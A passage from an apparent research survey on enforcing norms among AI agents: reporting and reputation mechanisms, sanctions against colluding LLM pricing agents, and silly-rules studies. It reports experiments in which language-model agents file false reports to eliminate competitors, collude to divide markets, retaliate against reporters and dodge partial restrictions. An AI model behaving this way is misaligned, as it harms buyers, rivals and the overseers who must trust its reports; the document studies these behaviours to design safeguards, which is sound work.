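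The fee is one token per post. Before a post appears, the system asks for volunteers to check it, and every agent with fewer than a threshold of k tokens volunteers. The system picks one at random. Checking takes a little effort, and the checker earns nothing if the post complies. If the post breaks the norm, the system discards it and the checker receives 1/b tokens, where b is the share of posts that break the norm. For example, if one post in five breaks the norm, finding one earns five tokens. The average reward is therefore one token per check, the same as the fee for a post. Agents volunteer because they will need tokens to post later.

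The poster's token goes to a randomly chosen agent, and another agent, chosen at random from those with enough tokens, pays the checker. This keeps the total number of tokens constant, which prevents both a surplus that would remove the need to volunteer and a shortage that would stop agents from posting.

Alechina, Halpern and colleagues prove that the scheme has an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by changing only its own behaviour. If violations are accidental, and the agents are numerous and patient enough, then in one equilibrium volunteers check every post and no violation gets through. In another, nobody checks anything, so the designer has to announce the better equilibrium and rely on enough agents to follow it.

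When violations are deliberate, perfect enforcement is impossible. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one is worth κ, which is greater than 1. If checkers caught every bad post, nobody would submit any. Checkers would then earn nothing and would stop checking, and bad posts would become profitable again. The scheme therefore aims for a low rate of bad posts, β*, which the designer chooses. Checkers earn 1/β* tokens per discovery, and the system has each post checked with probability 1 − 1/κ, which makes good and bad posts equally profitable. If the observed rate of bad posts, β, moves away from the target, the probability becomes

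1 − β*/(βκ)

For example, if a bad post is worth twice as much as a good one, the system has half of all posts checked. If the target rate of bad posts is 1% and the observed rate rises to 2%, the system has 75% of posts checked, and bad posts are no longer worth making. The designer can set the target as low as they like, but not at zero, because checkers need some bad posts to find.

False accusations earn nothing in this scheme, because the system pays a checker only if it provides valid evidence of a violation, which anyone can verify almost instantly. Checkers are also selected at random, which makes collusion difficult because a seller can't choose its own. The proofs apply to very large populations, but in simulations with only 1,000 agents the distribution of tokens stayed close to the predicted one.

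These results depend on the strong assumptions that a checker always recognises a violation, that its evidence settles the matter, and that the norm forbids a single action rather than a sequence of steps. The assumptions suit a false battery figure, where the data sheet is the evidence, but not the phrase "all-day battery", because reasonable judges may disagree about whether it misleads. In separate work, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues extended the idea to disputed standards by using the community's majority view as the test. The theory also assumes that agents weigh costs against rewards consistently, which Ye and Steinhardt point out does not hold for language models.

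### When agents use reports against competitors

Ye and Steinhardt used simulations to study how language-model agents report each other. In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents each promoted a product, and simulated users voted for the posts they liked best. In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answered the same request, and simulated users chose the winner. In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake, and all of them lost their income if the fish stock collapsed. The researchers adapted the norms from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and terms, and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. Each simulation ran for 15 rounds, and agents could report any number of others in each round.

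Half of the agents in every population were "good" and half were "bad". The researchers made one type of bad agent by giving a model extra training on bad advice and insecure computer code, none of it related to marketing, chatbots or fish. Its good counterpart received the same amount of training on sound advice and secure code. The other three types of bad agent differed only in their instructions, which ranged from an order to win at all costs to an explicit order to misuse the reporting system. Four types of bad agent in three environments gave 12 settings.

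At first, the system removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the specially trained bad agents filed a much higher proportion of false reports than the good agents did, and the system removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators. Nobody had trained the bad agents to misuse reports, but some wrote in their reasoning that removing a competitor would help their own product. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B.

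In the fishing environment, however, these agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think self-interest explains both results. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, while a fishing agent gains most from the removal of rivals that deplete the stock. Agents told only to win at all costs did not distinguish between those rivals and others, and they made so many false reports in the fishing environment that most agents were gone within three rounds.

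In early trials of the chatbot experiment, the agents rarely reported anyone, so the researchers added a reminder to consider their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Every agent received the reminder, but mentioning the two together may have encouraged some agents to connect them. The marketing agents misused reports without that reminder, so it can't explain the whole effect.

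### Weighing reports by the reporter's record

The obvious improvement is to check a report before acting on it. In a mechanism called Checked, a small language model reviews the reported agent's recent actions and the stated reason, and the system removes the agent only if the model confirms a violation. This protects many compliant agents, but a false report carries no penalty, so a bad agent can try again in the next round. Another mechanism, Backfire, removes the reporter whenever the model rejects a report. This discourages false reports, but it punishes honest mistakes as severely as deliberate lies.

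The two remaining mechanisms keep a reputation score for each agent:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + φ(f))

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the checking model has confirmed, f is the number that it has rejected, and φ determines how much the rejected reports count. Ye and Steinhardt set α to 2 and β to 1, so every agent starts as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one, with a reputation of 2/3. In the symmetric version, RepVote, each false report counts once:

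φ(f) = f

In the escalating version, EscRepVote, the first false report counts k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times, and so on:

φ(f) = k · f(f + 1)/2

An agent with one valid report and two false ones has a reputation of (2 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 2) = 3/6, or 0.50, under the symmetric rule. Under the escalating rule with k = 3, the two false reports count as 3 + 6 = 9, so its reputation is 3/(3 + 1 + 9) = 3/13, or about 0.23.

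When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's reputation score to the target's suspicion score, and the small model checks the target only once the suspicion score reaches 2/3. One new agent's report is enough to trigger a check, but it takes reports from two agents with a reputation of 0.50, or three with a reputation of 0.23. A false report never removes its author, but it makes the author's later reports less likely to trigger a check, which also reduces the small model's work.

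A weakness of the symmetric rule is that an agent can offset false reports with valid ones. After two false reports, it needs four valid ones to restore its reputation to 2/3, compared with 18 under the escalating rule. Over 300 reports, an agent that keeps its reputation at or above 2/3 can file 100 false ones under the symmetric rule but only nine under the escalating rule.

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed, round by round. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removals would give, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. Their results across the 12 settings come out as follows:

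| Mechanism | What happens after a report | Settings in which it scored highest | Its lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The system removes the reported agent | 0 | 0.74 |
| Checked | The system removes the agent if a model confirms the violation | 2 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | As in Checked, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 5 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | A model checks the target once reporters' reputations add up to 2/3 | 1 | 1.25 |
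| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but each further false report costs more reputation | 4 | 1.77 |

The escalating rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire won more settings outright, all with bad agents whose instructions hinted at or ordered misusing reports. Such agents constantly file false reports, and each rejected report removes one of them. But against the specially trained agents in the chatbot environment, Backfire scored 0.72, which was worse than chance and the lowest score of any mechanism. A designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect has good reason to prefer the escalating rule.

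Small differences between scores mean little. In the marketing environment with specially trained agents, the escalating rule scored 2.76 in the main experiment and 3.40 in a smaller one, both with a penalty factor of 3. The smaller experiment also tried factors of 1, 5 and 7. A factor of 3 did best in six of nine settings, but the results rose and fell without a clear pattern.

The simulations were also much simpler than a real marketplace. Every agent was either good or bad. Language models decided who had really broken the norms, and the two models compared as judges agreed on only 81% to 89% of agents. None of the bad agents tried to fool the checking model directly, as a sophisticated one might. The scores also don't depend on how common violators are, although this matters a great deal in practice. If 1% of agents are violators, a mechanism that removes violators at ten times the rate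 of compliant agents still removes about ten compliant agents for every violator. However, a population with fewer bad agents would presumably file fewer false reports too.

Fifteen rounds are also too few to reveal a problem with the escalating rule. Under its formula, the reputation of any agent that keeps making mistakes, however rarely, eventually falls towards zero. If 5% of an honest agent's reports are judged wrong, through either its own error or the checking model's, its reputation is 0.68 after 100 reports, just above the starting level. It is 0.64 after 120 reports and keeps falling from then on. On a platform that runs for years, the most active honest reporters would gradually lose their influence unless old mistakes expired.

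### Harm that belongs to no single agent

Reporting a violation requires naming a violator, but some harmful patterns have no obvious culprit. Under the growth rule in Ye and Steinhardt's fishing environment, the lake can replace at most 225 fish per round. If 20 agents each take 15, the total is 300, and the stock shrinks until the fishery collapses. No single agent could prevent this by not fishing, because the other 19 would still take 285.

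A quota solves this problem. If a rule allows each agent 11 fish, an agent that takes 15 has broken it, whatever the others do. Similarly, if the two cars enter the narrow stretch together, the ban on being there at the same time doesn't determine who is at fault, but under the priority rule, the car from the left is at fault.

Auditors may find a collusive outcome, such as high prices, without being able to trace it to a specific agent, component or training choice. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call this the attribution problem in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*. Investigators of human cartels can look for minutes of meetings or written agreements, but pricing agents may never have made an agreement. Similar prices don't prove coordination either, since agents with similar designs or training data may arrive at the same price independently. In a new kind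 of market, auditors may also have no reliable baseline for comparison.

Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying recorded episodes under changed conditions, such as with some messages removed, to see whether the pattern persists. This could expose sellers that coordinate through messages. But if each seller expects its rivals to match every price cut, as in the earlier pricing example, removing the messages will change nothing, and the marketplace will still have no particular seller to suspend.

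## Choosing sanctions that deter and allow a return to good standing

A marketplace that catches a seller breaking a rule has to choose a sanction. A light penalty may leave the breach profitable, but a heavy one does serious harm if the monitor was mistaken. Simple arithmetic gives the penalty needed to deter a firm interested only in profit. The same arithmetic may not apply to language-model agents, which own nothing and may not care whether anyone switches them off.

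### When a breach stops paying

Suppose two firms supply a market. Each earns 700 a round if they compete and 900 if they collude, so collusion is worth 200 a round to each. A regulator detects collusion with probability p and then imposes a sanction that costs the firm S. A colluding firm can expect to keep 900 − pS. If that is no more than the 700 it could earn honestly, a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to collude. In *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (2026), which reports the experiment with simulated firms, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues write this condition as

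pS ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit from the breach, here 200.

If the fine is 35% of the round's profit, S is 315, and the regulator has to detect collusion in at least 200/315, or about 63%, of rounds. The required rate falls to about 30% with a fine of 75%, and to about 22% with a fine of 100%. A regulator with poor monitoring can therefore compensate with larger fines, up to a point.

The sanction has to cover the whole period in which the firms gained from colluding. If they collude for five rounds before the regulator notices, each has gained 1,000, but a fine of one round's entire profit takes back only 900, so even certain detection would not deter them. One solution is to make the penalty grow with the harm. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) draws on a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, fixed fines alone have no effect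 on the price a cartel eventually settles on, while damages that accumulate with the overcharge lower it.

The probability of detection is often a product of smaller probabilities, such as the chance that someone reports an offence and the chance that the report succeeds. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten language-model agents in a simulated town where they could punch, intimidate and rob one another. An agent that intimidated another gained 80 points of "Influence", which raised its pay, but lost 210 if a report against it was proven. In one version of the town, a signed record of every action proved any accurate report. But victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points, less than the 80 gained. In another version, meant to imitate reliance on witnesses, a report of intimidation succeeded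 about 49% of the time, and the expected penalty was only 34 points. To offset the gain from intimidation, the agents would have had to report 38% of cases in the first version and 78% in the second.

False accusations make deterrence harder too. Suppose the regulator wrongly fines a competing firm in 20% of rounds. At a rate of 35%, each wrongful fine costs the firm 245, or 49 a round on average, so honest competition is now worth only 651. The regulator then has to detect collusion in 79% of rounds instead of 63%. If q is the chance of punishing a compliant firm and S′ is what that firm loses, the condition becomes

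pS − qS′ ≥ Δπ

A larger fine increases the expected penalty for honest firms as well as colluding ones. If the regulator fines both equally often, a fine on profits gives neither a reason to compete, however high the rate.

### What a penalty takes from an agent that owns nothing

The condition holds for agents that are still learning by trial and error, because a fine lowers the reward they learn from. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman had five such agents draw on a shared resource that regrew more slowly once they had depleted it. A regulator set a limit on consumption and fined any agent that exceeded it. With the two largest of four fines, the agents tended to settle on a higher total harvest over time because they left more of the resource to regrow. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar result for learning algorithms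 that set prices, whose collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty for pricing above the market average increased.

Most language-model agents do not learn this way once they are in use. The model stays the same, so a fine can affect its next decision only through something it reads, such as a notice or a lower profit figure. The operator may also notice the loss and change the agent's instructions, but that is a penalty on the operator. The usual sanctions therefore work in quite different ways:

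| Sanction | What the marketplace does | How it can affect later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the agent that it broke a rule | The agent has to read the notice and act on it |
| Fine | Deducts money from the seller's earnings | The agent's profit falls, which matters to it if its instructions are to raise profit |
| Loss of reputation | Lowers the rating that buyers see | Sales fall, but the agent has to connect this with the breach |
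| Loss of a capability | Switches off private messages, for example | Breaches that need the capability become impossible |
| Suspension | Closes the account for a week | The agent can't break the rules there for a week, and loses the sales |
| Removal | Closes the account for good | The agent can't return, unless its operator opens another account |
| Credit | Reduces a later penalty in return for good conduct | Compliance pays, if the agent plans that far ahead |

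Suspension, removal and the loss of a capability restrict an agent regardless of its goals. Idowu and colleagues suggest milder forms of exclusion, such as letting an offender continue to trade only in a sandboxed market or with a limited set of partners. The effect of the other sanctions, and of the threat of suspension or removal, depends on the agent's goals.

A profit-seeking agent has a reason to avoid fines even if it has no money of its own, because fines reduce the profit it has been told to increase. It may not have a similar reason to avoid being removed. Researchers can add a threat of removal to its instructions, but so can an operator with other aims. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), one set of instructions said that sellers would lose their trading licence if they colluded. Another included a message from the "CEO" saying that the company would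 decommission them if they did not maintain healthy profit margins. A marketplace that threatens to remove agents for colluding can't prevent an operator from threatening to decommission them for low profits.

In the simulated town, fines hardly affected the aims of one agent, Anchor, whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". In the two versions of the town described above, Anchor committed 86% of all crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, which was the time between turns. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report against it as further conflict, and losing Influence did not stop it from pursuing more. Offenders also took revenge, committing 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

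The other nine agents committed 28 crimes in the version with uncertain proof and 11 in the version with the signed record. The signed record may have deterred crime, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' instructions also differed. Agents read that a reported crime "may be proven" in the first version and "is always proven" in the second, so the wording alone might account for the difference. All the agents ran on the same model, and the researchers designed the record-keeping system they were testing.

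Software that refused every criminal action did stop Anchor. In five runs with this software, no crimes occurred, although agents attempted 37, 36 of them by Anchor. Partial restrictions were less reliable. In one run that allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. A marketplace that switches off a seller's private messages should likewise expect the seller to try signalling through public prices.

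Even an agent with a suitable goal may not respond to a penalty. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for karma, a score for popular posts, and lost some of it when a harmful post was removed. Nine of the ten would have earned more karma by replacing their harmful posts with harmless ones that scored their own average. Yet agents that had just been penalized still chose harmful content at high rates in the next round. The deterrence condition determines whether a breach is worth committing, but an agent still has to work this out from experience or learn it from someone else.

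### Graduated sanctions and honest mistakes

Suppose a manufacturer corrects a data sheet from twenty hours of battery life to twelve, and a seller's agent takes a day to notice. The listing is false for that day, and the monitor is right to flag it. But suspending the seller for a week would treat it like one that had invented the figure. A system of graduated sanctions starts with a warning and moves on to fines and suspension only if the breaches continue, so a mistake that the agent quickly corrects leads only to a warning. The marketplace also needs a record of the sanctions it has already tried. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* describes a process in which one component uses the history of earlier sanctions to choose the next, and another checks afterwards whether the sanction worked.

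Agents can exploit a mild first sanction. Suppose the two firms from the earlier example face a regulator that detects collusion in half of all rounds and first issues a warning that lapses after six rounds. The firms can collude until they receive a warning, which takes two rounds on average, then compete for six rounds and start again. Each gains 400 every eight rounds and never pays a fine. The regulator can prevent this by keeping the lapsed warning on file, so that the next breach brings a fine.

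At the top of the scale, an agent may have nothing left to lose. A firm that forfeits all its profit whatever it does, for example, loses nothing more by continuing to collude. A restorative path gives the agent a reason to comply by setting out how it can regain good standing. For the false listing, this might mean correcting the figure, offering refunds to buyers who relied on it, and then trading for a week without another breach. Unlike a fine alone, the correction and refunds also repair some of the harm.

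Idowu and colleagues warn that heavy sanctions for anything resembling coordination may also deter agents from legitimate cooperation. Two sellers might stop sharing a delivery service, for example, because a monitor could mistake it for a cartel. The risk is greater when regulators infer an agreement from high profits. Economists often explain collusion by the threat of retaliation against any firm that deviates, but *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) found no significant retaliation among language-model traders that had not been told to punish, including those earning at least the competitive profit. An agent that had been told to punish reacted to random noise when nobody had deviated, and showed no significant response to a real deviation. Putting such an agent in charge of punishment would mostly produce mistakes.

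Some human systems reduce penalties for offenders that confess. The European Commission fined a cartel of truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, but MAN escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose similar leniency for agents: the first to hand over its records would avoid the sanction, and later ones would get smaller reductions. Each colluding agent would then risk another confessing first, which increases the chance of detection without extra monitoring. Idowu and colleagues expect leniency to work particularly well against collusion without an explicit agreement. That seems optimistic, because an agent that has merely learned to match its rival's prices may have no evidence to offer beyond prices that the regulator can already see.

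### The Cournot market experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a system of graduated sanctions, which included a way back to good standing, with a written prohibition alone. They ran the experiment in a simulated Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output sets the price. The system was meant to make compliance the more profitable choice, as Pierucci and colleagues recommend in a companion theory paper.

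Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products. Every round, each firm divided up to 100 units of production between the products. Each model was told to maximise long-run profit. The models could not message each other, but they saw the prices, quantities, profits and market shares of the previous 30 rounds and could keep notes. The design followed a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which each firm had lower production costs for a different product. In that study, the models soon divided the market, with each firm specialising in the product it could make more cheaply.

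The researchers ran this market under three regimes. In the ungoverned regime, the firms had only their ordinary instructions. In the "constitutional" regime, the instructions also contained a fixed notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. The notice mentioned that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but breaking its rules brought no penalty. The institutional regime replaced this notice with the governance graph, the monitoring program and the programmed penalties described earlier.

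The sanctions began with a warning, which cost nothing. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, depending on the firm's record, with a minimum of $200. A suspension stopped a firm's production for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired with time. A firm could also earn a credit through two consecutive rounds of improved market measures and use it to reduce a fine by one level.

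GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two models, making six configurations. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each configuration 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. They chose the penalty settings in earlier trials and fixed them before collecting these results.

Each run received a collusion tier from 0 to 4. The score combined how concentrated sales were in each product with how much each firm specialised, both relative to what independent, profit-maximising firms would have done. For example, a run counted as severe (tier 4) if concentration was more than 80% above that benchmark or specialisation was more than 150% above it.

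| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution lowered the mean tier in all six configurations, by between 0.86 and 1.73. If it had no effect, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The prohibition made almost no difference on average, but the results varied by configuration. When the firms read the prohibition, the mean tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini in both roles and fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast. Each figure is based on only 15 runs, so both changes could be partly due to chance.

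The institution issued 303 warnings and 427 fines over the 90 runs, and 81 runs had at least one sanction. In those 81 runs, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. If the firms had worked out in advance that collusion would be unprofitable, the institution would have issued few fines. The results suggest instead that firms often broke the rules first and changed course, if at all, after a penalty. Operators of a marketplace that uses such a system should therefore expect some harm before conduct improves.

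Suspensions were rare. The institution carried out 12 and refused 244 other requests because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. It granted only 30 credits, of which firms used 24. The main comparison had no version without credits or other ways to recover, so it can't show whether the restorative path contributed to the result. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* calls for experiments that vary the restorative path.

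### Separating the fines from the notices

The experiment provides good evidence that the whole package changed how the firms divided the market, but much weaker evidence that the fines caused the change or that buyers benefited.

The monitoring program and the final score used the same market measures, concentration and specialisation. A firm that learned to keep those measures low would avoid fines and also score well, even if both firms still restricted output and buyers still overpaid. Total profit was 16% lower than in the ungoverned regime, which might mean buyers paid less, but fines account for some of the fall. Prices and total output would be better measures of the benefit to buyers, as long as the monitor did not also use them.

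The second problem is that firms in the institutional regime also received specific advice. Besides reporting each firm's standing and penalties, the notices they read every round included the line "Diversify across commodities; avoid durable market division/specialisation." A firm that followed this advice would improve its score even if nobody fined it. The fixed prohibition had also banned specialising, but it gave firms no feedback on their conduct. The institution therefore differed from the prohibition in its fines, its feedback and its advice, and any of these could have produced the improvement.

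Small changes in wording can have large effects on such agents. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, had three agents contribute to a common fund and eliminated one if the fund fell short. One rule eliminated the agent with the fewest resources. GPT-5.1 populations eliminated this agent in 81% of games when the text of the rule named it as the one that would lose, but in only 22% when the text left the loser anonymous, although the payoffs were identical. Chen recommends changing one rule at a time while holding everything else constant.

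For the Cournot market, this would mean running all four combinations of fines and notices:

| | No notices | Notices with standing and advice |
|---|---|---|
| No fines | Ungoverned regime | Missing |
| Fines | Missing | Institutional regime |

If notices alone produced the same improvement, the fines would be unnecessary, at least in this market. Improvement from fines alone would mean that the firms must have been responding to lower profits. A notice that threatens fines would be false in a condition without them, so researchers could remove the threat from both versions of the notice and keep only the firm's standing and the advice. They could also add a condition in which each firm pays fines on a schedule copied from another run. The firm would lose as much money, but its conduct would not affect the fines, so any improvement could not be a response to the incentive.

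Garra's experiment covers part of this comparison in a different market, where two firms run by the model DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. It measured prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge. Without regulation, firms instructed to avoid undermining profitability averaged 0.57. A warning that the market was monitored, without a penalty, reduced the average to 0.24. A penalty that grew with accumulated overcharging reduced the average to 0.08, although the firms were not told about it and saw only their lower profits. A search of their written plans found no clear sign that they had recognised the penalty.

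This is the best available evidence that a penalty can work without an explanation, and the index measures what buyers pay. But Garra had only seven runs for each combination of instructions and regulation, all with one model. That is too few runs to be confident that the penalty works better than the warning. When the instructions instead pointed out that firms sell more at lower prices, the average price was slightly below the competitive price even without regulation, so neither measure had any overpricing to correct on average.

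Fines had little effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper from the same ICML conference, in which a language model acting as a "Warden" penalised firms in a similar pricing game. Collusion, measured on an index based on profits instead of prices, fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. The deterrence condition probably explains why. Without fines, a firm earned an average of 27.36 a round, compared with 22.30 under full competition, so the extra profit from high prices was about 18% of its earnings. The Warden's fines were generally only a few percent of profits, far too little to make competition more attractive.

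The same study shows that a profit-based index can suggest improvement even when buyers are worse off. When the instructions told firms to avoid both collusion and penalties, the index fell from 0.44 to 0.21, but the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.96, slightly above the monopoly price of 1.93. The firms were charging so much that they lost sales. This result came from a small model, and the larger GPT-5.4 responded to such instructions more sensibly.

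These comparisons come mainly from markets with two firms, where suspending one leaves the other with a monopoly until the suspension ends. With two firms, the regulator can also easily identify the participants in a suspicious pattern, whereas with fifty it might have to decide which of them had merely followed the market. More sellers may also make collusion harder to sustain. When Garra added a third seller that set random prices around the competitive level, the other two lowered their prices below the new competitive benchmark without any fines or warnings.

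## Agents that learn and enforce norms among themselves

The institutions described so far rely on a monitor and an official who imposes penalties. Many human groups manage without either. For example, no official fines a driver who refuses to let others merge on a motorway, but other drivers honk. If artificial agents could enforce norms on one another, a marketplace would need fewer officials. But a newcomer would have to infer the group's norms from other members' reactions.

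### A shared classification and voluntary punishment

In 2012, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast proposed a model of groups that enforce norms, which much of the work on learning agents has adopted. In the model, a classification sorts all conduct into punishable and not punishable, and everyone knows that everyone else knows it. An enforcement mechanism then gives members a reason to avoid punishable conduct. Hadfield and Weingast concentrate on groups whose ordinary members enforce the classification through third-party punishment. This is a sanction imposed by people whom the breach did not directly harm, often at some loss to themselves, and it can range from criticism to exclusion.

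Suppose a seller gains 200 by giving a false figure for a battery, and other traders can refuse to deal with it. Each refusal costs the seller 50 and the refusing trader 10. If only one trader refuses, that trader loses 10 and the seller is still 150 ahead. If five refuse, the seller loses 250, which is more than it gained by lying. Refusing therefore makes sense only for a trader who expects enough others to do the same.

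Agents that are willing to punish also need a shared classification of what to punish. If three traders boycott sellers that exaggerate and three others boycott sellers that undercut them on price, neither group is large enough to deter anyone. If all six punished the same conduct, they could stop it.

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) points out that many patterns of punishment could make a breach unprofitable, so the agents have to settle on one. An authority such as a chief or a court can help by announcing what is punishable. This arrangement is stable if no agent can do better by following a private standard while the others follow the authority.

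The model reduces the problem of getting agents to cooperate to that of getting them to punish the same things. It still depends on members who are willing to punish even when doing so leaves them worse off, and why people do this is a long-standing puzzle in research on human evolution.

### Silly rules

Human groups enforce many norms that seem to have no use. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls these "silly rules". A rule is important if complying with it directly benefits another agent, as with a speed limit, and silly if not, as with a dress code. Silly rules can still mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

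The paper's example comes from a study of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and smoke every part of the arrow. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of them. Much of this work doesn't help them hunt, but the villagers mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with them. A robot that copied only the useful steps would make good arrows but break the group's norms.

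Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help members of a group learn whether bystanders would act against someone who cheated, which they want to know before relying on the group. High-stakes situations may be too rare to reveal this quickly, but people can show every day that they enforce a silly rule such as a dress code.

They tested the argument in simulated groups of 100 agents. Each interaction involves a potential victim, a bystander and an outsider who may break a rule. The outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 if not. A silly rule doesn't affect the victim's payoff. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction to signal that they are punishers. Members can leave permanently for a payoff of zero, so staying is worthwhile if more than half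 of the group are punishers, ignoring the loss from signalling.

Members don't know the true share of punishers. A member whose prior belief and experience together amount to α punishers and β non-punishers estimates it as

α / (α + β)

Silly interactions are additional to the important ones, so if 90% of interactions are silly, a member observes ten bystanders for every important interaction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling is free, the expected loss from not knowing the true share of punishers falls to zero as the proportion of silly interactions approaches 100%, because members can learn nearly everything they need to know before an important interaction occurs.

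The researchers then simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of settings, in three scenarios:

| Scenario | True share of punishers | Members' initial belief (α : β) | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 30 : 20 | Groups shrink and collapse more often as signalling becomes costlier |
| Shaken confidence | 60% | 1.2 : 0.8 | More groups survive, if signalling is cheap |
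| Real decline in enforcement | 40% | 1.2 : 0.8 | Groups break up sooner, if signalling is cheap |

Members initially estimate the share of punishers at 60% in all three scenarios, but their confidence in that estimate differs widely. After meeting one non-punisher, a member of the stable group lowers its estimate to 59%, while a member whose confidence has been shaken lowers it to 40%. A few unlucky encounters can therefore break up a group that is working well. When 90% of interactions involved silly rules, about three-quarters of the shaken groups survived 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. In the third scenario, members are better off leaving, and silly rules helped them learn this quickly.

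Members of the stable group already know what they need to know, so silly rules only add signalling costs. At a signalling cost of 0.02, a punisher in a group with 90% silly interactions loses 0.2 for every important one, which cancels out the average gain of 0.2 that a victim gets from an important interaction. The case for silly rules therefore depends on a low signalling cost and on members being uncertain about enforcement. The simulation also fixes who is a punisher from the start, so it can't show whether silly rules make agents better at punishing.

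### Learning to punish by practising

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied agents that had to learn to punish. The agents used reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error to earn more reward. Each population had 12 agents, eight of which took part in each 1,000-step episode. The agents moved around a grid and earned 4 points for each berry they ate. One of the 24 berry colours was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then the agent had eaten many other berries and could hardly tell which had caused the harm.

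Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. The researchers compared three sets of rules. The first had no taboos. The second made the poisonous berry taboo, and any agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour. An agent that hit a marked offender received 35 points, a net gain of 15. The third added a taboo on one harmless berry, enforced in the same way.

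Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they first became skilled at hitting marked offenders, which then made eating a taboo berry risky enough that they stopped. Populations with an additional silly rule, a taboo on a harmless berry, ate more taboo berries at first and punished more. Later they ate fewer taboo berries than the other populations, even though twice as many were forbidden, and they spent less time poisoned. Some populations with only the taboo on the poisonous berry relapsed into hitting innocent agents, but those with the silly rule did not. Punishing takes the same skills whether the berry is harmless or poisonous, so the silly rule probably helped by giving the agents more practice.

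Each correct punishment reduced the group's total reward by 20 points, and each misdirected one by 55. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that the populations with the silly rule earned more than those without it only in the middle stages. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was significant in the third and fourth periods. The benefit tended to be larger with more players, more types of berry or slower poison, though it didn't rise steadily with any of them.

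These agents had a much easier problem than the traders in a boycott. They earned 15 points for every offender they hit, whether or not anyone else joined in. They also didn't need to agree on the rules, because the environment marked the offenders. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a "lawspeaker" declared the law but private individuals enforced it. Their results suggest that agents can learn to enforce an existing classification, provided they are rewarded for doing so.

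### Working out what a group expects

Agents without such marks have to infer the classification from how others behave. In a 2023 paper on learning norms from public sanctions, Vinitsky and colleagues designed agents to do this. According to Sarkar and colleagues, each agent observes which behaviour the others approve or disapprove of and learns its own classifier of acceptable conduct from these examples. This creates a "bandwagon" effect that stabilises the norm. But the method depends on sanctions being public, and Sarkar and colleagues note that in practice agents may see too few of them to learn from.

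Their own solution is for language-model agents to learn whose announcements the group enforces. In their simulated farming community, one or more "Chieftains" declare which fruit everyone should harvest. The other residents follow fixed programs and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit. A newcomer, run by GPT-4 and told only to "be a good citizen", has to find out which chieftain's declarations the residents enforce, if any.

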